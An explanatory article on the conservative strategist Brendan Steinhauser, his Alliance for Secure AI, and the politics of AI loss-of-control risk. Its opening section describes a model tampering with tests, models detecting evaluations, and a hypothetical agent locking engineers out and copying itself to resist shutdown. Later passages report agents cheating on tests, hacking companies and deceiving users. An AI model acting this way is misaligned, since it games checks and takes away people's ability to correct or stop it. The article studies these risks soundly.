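# Brendan Steinhauser's conservative case against losing control of advanced AI

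## Steinhauser and the start of his work on AI, 2024 to early 2025

Brendan Steinhauser is a Republican political strategist from Texas who founded and runs The Alliance for Secure AI (the Alliance), a bipartisan nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI. His central claim is that technology companies are building systems they may be unable to control. He makes this case mainly to conservatives, appealing to national security, self-government, family, faith and distrust of Big Tech, his name for the largest technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, members of Congress from both parties were floating AI proposals amid similar concern that developers were losing control of their most advanced models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

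### What losing control would mean

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. The argument that this could happen starts from how developers make these systems, and it does not depend on the machine being malicious or conscious.

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behavior line by line. They pick something they can measure, such as passed tests or approval from human raters, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the system to score higher. Scoring well usually overlaps with doing what the developers wanted, but not always. For example, a coding system scored on passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Weak systems seldom find such shortcuts, but more capable ones find more of them, including some their developers never thought of. Alignment is the work of getting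 a system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

The makers might not notice the gap, because nobody can yet reliably read a system's aims from the billions of numbers inside it, so they mostly judge it by how it behaves in tests. A system with a slightly wrong goal can behave well while the tests resemble its training and go wrong only when it meets something new. If it can also distinguish tests from real use, the makers can learn very little from its good behavior in tests. In June 2025, the Transformer newsletter issue *The moratorium fight continues* noted that research from Apollo, a group that evaluates AI models, had found that language models "often know when they are being evaluated".

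Resistance to correction also comes from the goal. Almost any goal is harder for a system to reach if someone switches it off or retrains it toward a different goal, so a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid both. Suppose a firm puts an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) in charge of keeping its website online. The engineers decide to take the site down for repairs, and the agent locks them out of their accounts because its job is to prevent downtime. The engineers can still stop the agent by pulling the plug, unless it has copied itself to machines they cannot reach, in which case they have lost control.

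Misuse, by contrast, is harm that people do using AI that stays under someone's control. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money is misusing AI, and the software is doing what its user wants. Misuse needs its own remedies, such as arresting fraudsters, because better alignment does nothing to stop them. Those arrests do nothing about the agent. Many other harms fit neither description, such as lost jobs or a chatbot that makes a teenager's depression worse.

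People in the field do not always separate loss of control from other dangers. Peyton Hornberger, the Alliance's communications director, described "two big buckets" of concern to Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, one for acute harms and the other for existential threats and long-term risks. She was sorting dangers by how large they are and how soon they might come. A terrorist's engineered virus and an AI that nobody can switch off would go in the same bucket, though only the second is loss of control.

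Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. Some politicians include resistance to human control in their definition of superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in 2026 would ban programs capable of surpassing human cognition and of resisting attempts to shut them down. It seems clearer to treat ability and resistance separately, because a system could outthink people and still accept correction, while a fairly limited one running on enough computers could be hard to stop.

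The evidence on how far real systems behave like the agent in the example has changed quickly. An analysis from the California State Assembly noted that some safety researchers had found "deceptive and self-preserving behaviors" in models, but it called the risks of the most advanced models "speculative and remote" for the moment. By September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were warning, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), about agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. By that account, the agents acted against their developers' intentions, which meets half of the definition. The other half requires that people can no longer stop the system, which is not the case while a company can still withdraw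 its model.

### A campaigner's training

Steinhauser learned political organizing in the Tea Party, the movement against taxes and federal spending that began in 2009. From that year to 2012 he was national director of federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, one of the groups that organized the movement. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Staff* page says he traveled to more than 40 states and led the organizing of the Taxpayer March on Washington on September 12, 2009, which it calls the largest protest by limited-government activists in US history. He then ran Senator John Cornyn's re-election campaign in 2014, and The Verge's *Both sides of the aisle hate the AI moratorium* (2025), an interview with him, adds the campaigns of two Texas congressmen, Michael McCaul and Dan Crenshaw.

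From this background, Steinhauser brought to AI a view of what makes Congress act, rather than technical training. He told The Verge that Republicans in Congress would keep following the industry's money until more ordinary people called their offices and turned up at town hall meetings, which is how Tea Party activists had pressured members of Congress in 2009. He gave the same reason for the Alliance's work in *Shifting the Narrative*, a rather promotional profile in International Business Times, saying Congress "needs to hear from their constituents, not just from Big Tech lobbyists".

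The other part of his method is building coalitions of people who disagree about nearly everything else. Steinhauser had already done this across party lines on education and criminal justice reform, according to Mark Beall, his first partner in AI work. Such campaigning can show that a great many people share a worry, but it can't show whether they are right. For that, Steinhauser depends on researchers and on the record of what AI systems have done.

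### 2024

Steinhauser's first known venture in AI was a super PAC that he and Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, founded in March 2024 under the name Americans for AI Safety. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that Beall believed the group was the first of its kind and planned to raise millions of dollars and "run a national voter education campaign on AI policy". The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile account, said the group's goal was strict AI regulation by the end of 2024.

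The launch came on the same day as the release of a study that Beall had co-written at Gladstone AI, a small consulting firm he had just left. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the study to March 11. The State Department paid $250,000 for the study, and Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people for it. The study warned of "catastrophic" national security risks and, in the worst case, a threat of human extinction, Egan reported for CNN in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

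Critics questioned both the study's evidence and the people involved. According to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the study rested on "theoretical arguments guided by experiments on today's less capable AI systems", and Gladstone itself said this basis had "significant limitations". The article also repeated a complaint by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, that "the same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom", with money from the billionaires who build the systems. Gebru was talking about AI safety circles in general, and her description is an odd fit for a Tea Party organizer. But VentureBeat did ask Beall whether he would seek donations from groups in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good and that was an early source of money for AI safety. He answered that he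 wanted as big a coalition as possible.

It is unclear what became of the super PAC. Steinhauser's biography on the Alliance's site does not mention it, and by the autumn of 2025 Beall was running government affairs for another group, the AI Policy Network. Very little that Steinhauser himself said or wrote about AI in 2024 seems to survive. VentureBeat quoted Beall at length but did not quote Steinhauser. The Verge also dates the start of his work on the Alliance to 2024, but that is the interviewer's summary from December 2025. Steinhauser's own account of 2024 comes mostly from the same interview, in which he was speaking from memory and had an organization to promote.

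In that recollection, public awareness of AI and of how fast it was moving was "just not there" throughout 2024. Beall had told VentureBeat that March that a vast majority of Americans were concerned about catastrophic risks. Both men could be right, because people will tell a pollster they are worried about something they otherwise never think about. For someone trying to get voters to phone their senator, that lack of attention matters more than the worry they report.

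Steinhauser dates the change to the last months of 2024. He credits much of it to journalists, naming Kevin Roose, Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He attributes most of the rest to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled American investors and politicians in January 2025. He acknowledges that such shifts are hard to measure and offers no figures.

There is some outside support for the claim that DeepSeek got Washington's attention. A House science subcommittee held a hearing on the company on April 8, 2025, where Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told members that he was "as stunned as all of you". Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the first heading in his testimony was "China Has Caught Up". But DeepSeek drew attention to a race. Steinhauser had to persuade people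 who had just learned that China was close behind, and who might well conclude that American companies should go faster.

### Founding the Alliance

Sources disagree by a month on when the Alliance opened. The Verge has July 2025. June is right: Transformer reported that it had "officially launched" in an issue from the first week of that month, and on June 30 The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) covered its first advertisements. The July date may simply reflect when people began to notice it. (The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced in 2026, is a separate body, made up of companies.)

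In the week the Alliance launched, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are mostly matters of misuse. The Alliance was taking up loss of control, which the journalist Garrison Lovely noted was missing from the government's announcement. Transformer relayed Lovely's observation and reported in the same issue that the Center for AI Policy, an older advocacy group, had closed for lack of money.

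The group's opening position was moderate. According to International Business Times, it was not calling for a halt to AI development, but wanted more work on alignment and on ways of understanding what happens inside AI systems. Steinhauser said that anyone building something more intelligent than people had better be sure they can keep it aligned with human values, and that "right now, we don't know that we can". This claim about uncertainty is much easier to defend than a prediction of disaster.

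The staff comes from both parties. On the right, besides Steinhauser, are Anang Mittal, who was head of digital for the Speaker of the House and creative director for Mitch McConnell when McConnell led the Senate Republicans, and Hornberger, who came from the libertarian group Young Americans for Liberty. Stephanie Justice, the press secretary, worked for the Democratic National Committee. The two people in charge of policy also come from the Democratic side. Riki Parikh worked for two Democratic senators and the Department of Homeland Security, and Caleb Knapp worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Parikh has also worked for Meta, one of the companies Steinhauser campaigns against. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Steinhauser signed for the group's lobbying arm, lists him, Parikh and Knapp as its three lobbyists for the last quarter of 2025.

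Steinhauser also sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group that Daniel Colson founded and runs. The group often polls voters on the concerns Steinhauser raises. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. When such figures are used to support his case, they come from an organization he helps guide.

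It is harder to establish who funds the Alliance. Its legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc. The grants database Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc* lists a San Francisco address, a tax-exempt ruling in 2025, and $100,000 each for assets, income and revenue. Those figures are hardly enough for an organization with ten staff and a six-figure advertising campaign, so they presumably predate the launch. Neither this listing, the staff page nor the lobbying report names a funder. A full tax return might not help much, since US law lets charities keep donors' names out of the public copy. The donors could be effective altruists, conservatives or people with no stake in the argument, and until the Alliance names them, outsiders cannot tell whether Gebru's complaint about money applies to it.

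## The case he put to conservatives in 2025

Steinhauser put his argument to conservatives in two columns for Townhall, a right-wing opinion site, and explained it at more length in his December interview with The Verge. His emphasis changed over those six months. The June column gives its gravest warnings about national security, and the September column focuses on the companies' political power. Family, faith and loss of control became prominent only in the December interview.

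### The dangers in the June column

The first column, *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, appeared in Townhall on June 21, 2025. In it, Steinhauser appeals partly to duty, arguing that conservatives had "absolutely no excuse for inaction" because they held power in Washington and in many states. He grants that the $300 billion or more the largest technology companies would invest in AI that year could bring the jobs and growth that conservatives want. He then asks whether conservatives trust those companies to develop AI safely with nobody checking.

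On national security, he invokes Ronald Reagan's fight against Soviet communism. He argues that conservatives should fight the Chinese Communist Party, rogue regimes and terrorist groups in the same spirit of "peace through strength". He warns that these groups could use advanced AI to develop a new bioweapon that kills hundreds of millions of people, take over power and water systems, or launch cyberattacks that cripple the country.

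He draws on grievances his readers already held against Big Tech, charging the industry with censoring social media and search results, colluding with the Biden administration and failing the public during the COVID-19 pandemic. He warns that AGI could let Big Tech and Big Government work together to track people, punish "bad behavior" and silence dissent. He cites the National Security Agency's 2013 spying scandal as a precedent and thinks AI could make such spying far worse.

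Sorting the column's dangers by who would do the harm gives this list:

| Danger in the column | Who would do the harm | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and a broken career ladder for the young | Employers | Economic harm |
| Wealth and power concentrated in San Francisco | Technology companies | Economic harm, partly political |
| Censorship | Companies, with officials' help | Misuse |
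| Mass surveillance and a police state | Companies and government together | Misuse |
| Chinese spying | Chinese agencies | Misuse |
| A new bioweapon | Hostile states or terrorists | Misuse |
| Takeover of power, water, communications and transport | Foreign enemies | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Foreign enemies and other bad actors | Misuse |
| Advanced AI developed without safeguards | Not stated | Could include loss of control |
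| Meta's pursuit of superintelligence, "but to what end?" | Not stated | Could include loss of control |
| AI's "very real threat to humanity" | Not stated | Could include loss of control |

Every danger that Steinhauser describes in any detail is caused by people. He warns about AI "in the wrong hands", which assumes that someone controls it. The last three rows could also apply to an AI that acts on its own, but he never describes one.

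Steinhauser plainly had the idea in mind, since he had warned of "catastrophic and even existential risks" in an article announcing the Alliance. Six days after the Townhall column, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance was preparing advertisements about AI "going rogue" for viewers of Newsmax and Fox News streaming, so he can't have thought conservatives would refuse to hear it. Perhaps a column asking politicians to act works better when it names enemies they already recognize.

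But because of this choice, someone persuaded by the June column might want to guard the power grid, keep advanced chips from China and arrest hackers, none of which would help engineers locked out of their own system. A reader could even conclude from the Reagan comparison that America should build more powerful AI faster. Some measures, such as having outsiders test a model before release, would help with both kinds of danger, but Steinhauser asks only for "proper safeguards" in the column and does not name any.

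### The companies' power in September

The second column, Townhall's *AI Is the Issue of Our Time*, came out on September 20. It responded to a $200 million commitment to new super PACs and other political groups that would back the AI industry. According to Woolf, the donors included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. OpenAI had also recently subpoenaed The Midas Project and Encode, two nonprofit AI industry watchdogs. Steinhauser compares the industry to Goliath and everyone else to David.

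Steinhauser also makes an argument about self-government. He writes that most voters want safeguards, but that companies can spend enough on elections to stop politicians from passing them. He calls checks and balances "imperative in a free society" and applies the principle to corporations, though Americans usually apply it to branches of government. He says part of the job of checking companies falls to nonprofits, including his own.

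The public mood he describes was real. Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*, a Washington Post report from that November, cites a Pew survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. His claim that AI was already destroying jobs across industries was less well supported. The same report mentions an October Yale study that found no discernible evidence of AI disrupting the labor market, although the heads of Walmart and Amazon were warning their workers to expect disruption.

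Loss of control over AI is missing from this column too, unless one counts the public losing control over companies. Steinhauser sometimes comes close to treating the two as the same worry. In December he told The Texas Tribune that without safeguards "big tech just sort of runs the country and we don't have a say". But a company could only run the country through AI if the AI obeyed it, so this would be misuse of AI rather than loss of control over it, though still a disaster for self-government.

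### Family, faith and "we could easily lose control of it"

By the time he spoke to The Verge in December, harm to children had become one of his main themes. He said lawmakers in conservative states were worried about families, young people's health and an "epidemic of mental health crises and suicides" related to AI. The best-known case was that of Adam Raine, who killed himself in April 2025 at age 16. His father told senators that a chatbot had encouraged his son and offered to write his suicide note, Woolf reported. The family sued OpenAI.

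When Steinhauser discusses faith, he speaks mostly as a strategist reporting what he hears. Religious leaders and ordinary people in Texas told him they feared AI as "something that will attempt to replace God", and talk of an all-knowing, ever-present machine offended them. He explained to Woolf the belief that God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, so nothing else should supersede them. He called this "the crux of what is going on on the right".

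That is an objection to what the companies are trying to make, and it would hold even if a superintelligence obeyed every order. It overlaps with loss of control only if being superseded means being overpowered. Believers also disagree about what conclusion to draw. Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly". Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's War Room podcast, told Woolf he considered the whole enterprise "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could take up.

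Steinhauser made his clearest statement about loss of control when The Verge asked him about Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who wanted to block state AI laws and stressed the race with China. Steinhauser said he respected and shared Cruz's dislike of onerous regulation. But he considered advanced AI "a different category", partly because "we could easily lose control of it".

Loss of control matters to his argument because a conservative who distrusts regulation needs a reason to make an exception for one industry. Layoffs, fraud and spying are weak reasons, since older technologies brought them too and the courts can punish offenders afterwards. An engineered plague or a machine that nobody can switch off might justify an exception, because acting afterwards could be too late.

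When the Alliance was new, he said only that nobody knew whether such systems could be kept aligned. The claim that we could *easily* lose control is stronger and needs stronger evidence, but in the interview he offers no mechanism or example. He adds that the companies are "clearly not taking the safety precautions that they need" and that there is "a ton of evidence" for this, but does not say what it is.

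### What distrust of the companies can prove

Both columns and the interview rely heavily on distrust. It is a good reason for oversight, but a much weaker reason to think that people could lose control of an AI.

When a social media company suppresses a post, its software is doing what the company wants. Steinhauser's censorship charges, if true, therefore show companies abusing tools they fully control. Even an honest, careful company could lose control of a very capable system if it couldn't tell what the system was aiming at. A dishonest rival with a perfectly obedient system would not have this problem, though the system's obedience would make the rival more dangerous.

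The chatbot cases come closer to showing a loss of control. If the Raines are right, a chatbot encouraged a boy to kill himself, which OpenAI presumably did not intend and failed to prevent. But OpenAI could still change or withdraw the chatbot. Tests of the models themselves would provide better evidence. International Business Times mentioned models that had manipulated, deceived and even threatened users in tests, and Steinhauser commented in the article that "this is not science fiction".

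Distrust of AI companies starts to matter once there is separate reason to think that advanced AI is hard to control. If control takes slow and expensive work, a company in a hurry has a motive to skimp on it, which makes a bad outcome more likely if one is possible. The public may have only the company's word that it did the work. This is a good argument for independent testing, published results and protection for employees who report problems.

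Distrust of the AI industry can also work against Steinhauser, because someone who thinks executives lie about the benefits of AI may well suspect them of lying about its dangers. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist and critic of the industry, told Woolf that companies talk about doom because they need to look revolutionary while raising trillions of dollars. McNamee also argued that applying statistics to stored data could never produce an existential risk. Later events weakened that argument. The AI agents that had hacked real companies by September 2026 ran on the kind of model he was dismissing. They did not threaten human existence, but they showed that such a model can have serious effects once it can act on other computers.

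### The fight over state AI laws

The political fight in 2025 was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*, 2025). Few people had noticed the provision. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said she would have voted no had she known it was there.

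A budget bill can pass the Senate by simple majority, but its provisions have to affect the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition, under which states could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. According to The Texas Tribune, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, said a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China.

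Most Democrats opposed the moratorium, as did Republican senators including Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she dropped it after Bannon and others protested to her office. On July 1, during 27 hours of continuous voting, the Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Inside Privacy.

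That margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. GovTech's *Senate Drops AI Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* notes that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after Blackburn pulled out. Mark Beall, Steinhauser's former partner, told Woolf that everyone had realized there weren't enough votes to keep it. With nearly all 47 Democrats opposed, a handful of Republicans were enough to defeat it, and most of the other Republicans then voted with the winning side.

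The Alliance played a small part. It was about a month old, and four days before the vote it was still preparing its advertisements. In Woolf's account of the defeat, Hawley, Blackburn, Cantwell, Bannon and the governors play the main roles, and Steinhauser appears only to explain evangelical opinion. But he gave reporters a conservative argument for state power, and he kept making it after the vote.

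The argument starts from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Steinhauser told The Texas Tribune in June that states have a "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens and can test laws that Congress may later copy. He also told GovTech that local officials would be on the front lines of any attack with an AI weapon, so they should be able to recommend limits on advanced AI. In December he gave a more practical reason, which was that Washington deadlocks, while Texas Republicans and Democrats had managed to agree. He told The Verge that many conservatives support federalism "at least in theory", and defend it harder when Washington is about to undo something they worked on.

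Efforts to preempt state AI regulation resumed within five months. On November 18 Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and House Republicans considered adding a ban to the annual defense bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Attorneys general and more than 270 state lawmakers objected. Steinhauser told the Washington Post that Trump was under pressure from a "small cabal of tech bros", adding that "MAGA is his base, and MAGA is not for this".

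Texas state senators sent their own letter in November. Angela Paxton, a Republican, had written alone to Cruz and Senator John Cornyn before the July vote, and Texas Scorecard quoted her as asking them to protect Texas's work "in the spirit of federalism". This time 15 colleagues joined her. The nine Republicans and seven Democrats who signed were a bare majority of the 31-member chamber, and Steinhauser told The Verge that their letter showed the two parties could work together. According to *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws*, a reply from the limited-government group Texas Policy Research, the senators warned about rapid progress toward AGI, foreign cyberattacks and AI's interactions with minors.

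Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, according to WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025). Trump then acted without Congress. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported on December 11 that he had signed an order against "the most onerous and excessive laws" in the states. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and took steps to withhold broadband money from states that had them, putting up to $3.3 billion at risk for Texas. It made an exception for child safety. Carol Alvarado, a Democrat who signed the Texas letter, argued that only Congress could override a state law.

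Steinhauser answered in a Fulcrum column, *President Trump Should Put America’s AI Interests First*, accusing the White House of abandoning federalism and the Founders' idea of limited government. He blamed David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who he said stood to gain personally.

Federalism suits dangers where failures are small and local, because states can then learn from each other's mistakes. If Tennessee's law against using AI to clone musicians' voices works badly, other states can see why and write a better one. But an AI that escaped its developer would not stay in the state whose law had failed to stop it. One state could still do a lot if it governed the companies building the most advanced systems, and critics quoted by the GW Regulatory Studies Center complain that California already sets rules for the whole country. That might help prevent loss of control, but Texans would be living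 under rules that Californians chose, which is awkward for an argument about self-government.

### Fearing government and asking it to regulate

The June column warns of a police state and then calls for government safeguards on AI. A libertarian could object that an agency strong enough to inspect or halt an AI system would also be well placed to take it over for spying.

Texas Policy Research objects on more practical grounds to the Texas AI law, which Steinhauser supports. It says the law will cost the state nearly $25 million over two years, add 20 state employees and expand the state's investigative powers. It also argues that large companies can afford to comply with many different state laws while small ones cannot, so rules meant to check Big Tech end up protecting it. The group wants a temporary federal pause while Congress writes a single national standard. Steinhauser also wants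 a federal framework, but they disagree about what should happen until Congress passes one, which could take years given how often it fails to act.

A reply to the libertarian can be pieced together from Steinhauser's writing. He fears that companies and government will act together with nobody able to stop them, and deregulation does not prevent that. In The Fulcrum, he complains that federal agencies were already working in sync with Amazon, OpenAI and Palantir under a president who was trying to get rid of AI rules. Laws can also restrain officials. The Texas law forbids government agencies from using AI to give people "social scores" and restricts the use of AI to limit anyone's access to political content. Steinhauser would divide oversight among the states, Congress and private watchdogs so that no single body held all the power.

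This is a good answer on surveillance, because a state can ban social scores without regulating the inner workings of AI models. Loss of control is harder to handle this way, because somebody must be able to order a dangerous system shut down wherever it is running, and fifty states acting separately would struggle to do that. Steinhauser asks Trump to work "transparently with Congress" on the federal framework, but he does not say who would have the power to shut a system down or what would keep them from abusing it.

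## How his case compares with effective-altruist and progressive arguments

Steinhauser did not always write like a conservative. His mid-2025 New York Daily News article announcing the Alliance could have come from almost any AI safety group. He wrote that the country stood at a crossroads that would determine "not just America's future but humanity's as well", and cited a growing consensus that AGI could arrive within two to five years. He also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The article does not mention Reagan or censorship, which feature heavily in his Townhall columns.

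The article explains no better than the columns how people might lose control of an AI. Steinhauser asks what limits society should place on autonomous systems, but both his examples are of misuse: a technology that cures cancer and also makes bioweapons, and energy software that someone turns against critical infrastructure. When he turned to conservatives, he mainly changed whom he described as threatened and whom he quoted about the danger.

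The Alliance's first advertisements complicate this comparison. The Hill reported that on June 30, 2025, the day before the Senate struck the moratorium, the group began a six-figure campaign in the Washington area, with one advertisement for Fox News and Newsmax and another for CNN and MSNBC. In the first, a clip from Ted Cruz's podcast shows Cruz asking Elon Musk the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity." Musk replies, "Likely 20 percent." Steve Bannon then warns that what technology companies call productivity means workers "eliminated." In the second, Ezra Klein predicts that AI will disrupt labor markets more than anything before it, and Bernie Sanders tells viewers that the jobs they have today won't exist in 10 or 15 years.

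Both audiences heard about jobs, but conservatives also heard the most extreme warning, extinction, nine days after a column that had barely hinted at it. One might have expected the extinction warning to go to liberals and the jobs argument to populists. The messengers differed more than the arguments did, since each side heard only from people it already listened to.

### Stakes, blame and remedies

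Effective altruists often judge a risk by multiplying how bad the outcome would be by how likely it is, and they try to count people equally wherever and whenever they live. By this measure, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive is as bad as the certain death of 80 million, and much worse if one also counts everyone who would then never be born. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reflects this concern with the whole future. It gives special weight to existential risks, meaning catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, and counts permanent dystopia as well as extinction among them.

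Progressives more often start with concerns about power. For *Generative Influence* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen reviewed five years of lobbying records and found an "unprecedented surge in AI lobbyists" while Congress failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way. Nam, a Duke University student, combines that complaint with fear of catastrophe in *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*, a 2026 column for a project of The Progressive magazine. Nam objects that twelve AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks "without public input or democratic mandate".

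| | Steinhauser, to conservatives | Effective altruists | Progressives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | American security, families, self-government and man's place in creation | Everyone alive and everyone who might live later | Jobs, public safety and a democratic say over companies |
| Who is to blame | Big Tech, officials who work with it, and hostile states | Competition that pushes everyone to cut corners, as well as careless or malicious people | The companies and the Trump administration's deregulation |
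| Authorities | Reagan, the Founders, religious leaders and voters | AI researchers and the practice of risk management | Safety researchers, company heads' own warnings and lobbying records |
| Remedy | State laws, a federal framework and, by 2026, government approval of powerful models | Reducing each source of risk before a disaster | State laws and a standing legal power to shut down dangerous AI |

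Steinhauser's case relies on largely the same forecast and experts as the effective-altruist and progressive arguments, if his launch article is included. Nam quotes the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Steinhauser quotes two of those executives in the launch article.

National security doesn't set him apart either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence modeled on the nuclear standoff. If one state made a bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt used to run Google, so the paper is not a product of the Tea Party, yet it is more hawkish than anything in Steinhauser's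 June column. Its proposal also fits loss of control rather better, because sabotage could stop a project whether its makers were losing control of the AI or still had it.

The disagreement about blame matters more in practice. If the problem is a few greedy or censorious executives, replacing them with better ones would fix it. The Center for AI Safety's survey instead describes competitive pressure that could lead companies and states to deploy unsafe systems "despite this being in no one's best interest". On that view, even patriotic, religious executives would be tempted to skimp on testing if a rival were about to beat them. Unlike the Townhall columns, the survey also sorts dangers by cause, into malicious use, racing, organizational accidents and rogue AIs.

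Steinhauser invokes Reagan as an opponent of communism but leaves out his record of deregulation. Roger McNamee, the venture capitalist who dismissed existential risk, told Woolf that the Reagan Revolution had taught Americans that capital "deserves to be protected from regulation", and that this eventually led to the present state of the AI industry.

Nam is the most specific about remedies. He points out that companies in California have 15 days to report an AI catastrophe and that no government body then has the power to act. He wants Congress to establish that power in advance so that officials could shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis began. His proposal directly addresses loss of control and fills a gap in Steinhauser's 2025 case, in which Steinhauser never settled who could order a shutdown. But progressives have their own reason to hesitate. A reporter for the left-leaning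 newsletter Spitfire News warned that any federal law the two sides won together would probably take effect under Trump, and that the left "rarely gets a say" in how officials carry out such laws.

### Other conservative arguments

The conservatives whose views are closest to Steinhauser's also use "control" in a political sense. The summary of Josh Hawley's June 2026 essay in The Free Press' *Artificial Intelligence* listing gives the underlying question as "who gets to set the rules", with Big Tech as the rival claimant, though the essay's title, "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It", sounds like a warning about runaway machines. Bannon has concentrated on jobs and had been warning Trump's supporters about them for more than a year, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

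Bannon and Steinhauser both signed a letter that more than 60 Trump allies sent the president in May 2026. The signatories asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release, comparing the models to nuclear systems and aircraft. But their examples concerned misuse of AI, which could help people design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate markets. They also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. The tests could also check whether a model resists being shut down, though the signatories did not give this as an example.

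*A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in the Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, makes a more direct conservative case for worrying about loss of control. It calls the alignment problem "original sin in silicon", arguing that flawed people will build machines that inherit their flaws and need restraint for the same reason governments do. The essay quotes Edmund Burke on society as a partnership that includes "those who are to be born", which brings it close to the effective altruists' concern for future people. It also accepts that states can experiment with AI policy, while existential risks require federal and international coordination.

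Original sin is a loose analogy, since even a morally perfect developer could train an AI toward the wrong goal. But conservatives' doubt that anyone can design a perfect system applies quite well to engineers who can't tell what goals their own system has. Steinhauser could make this argument without mentioning censorship, and it would give his readers a reason to worry about honest companies too.

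### The charge of a manufactured movement

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, offered a different explanation for the right's worries. In November 2025 he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured, Fortune (2025) reported. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups favoring strict regulation or moratoriums and traced much of their money to a small circle of effective-altruist donors. The donors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the America First group Bull Moose Project, estimates that effective-altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion, much of it on left-of-center causes.

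The most detailed accusation concerns Humans First, the group that organized the May letter. It began as a project of the Center for AI Safety and held town halls that brought left and right together. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that early money came from Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz-financed funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, two people who worked at the center incorporated Humans First without publicizing the connection. The Dossier called the group "a censorship vehicle" disguised as a popular movement. In April 2026 the group rebranded as a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the January 6 rally near the White House.

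Kremer rejected the charge. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". She said the change of direction happened because left and right had not been able to work in one organization, as "our lexicon is different". The connection was not entirely secret, since an organizer had told Spitfire News about the Center for AI Safety's role when its reporter asked.

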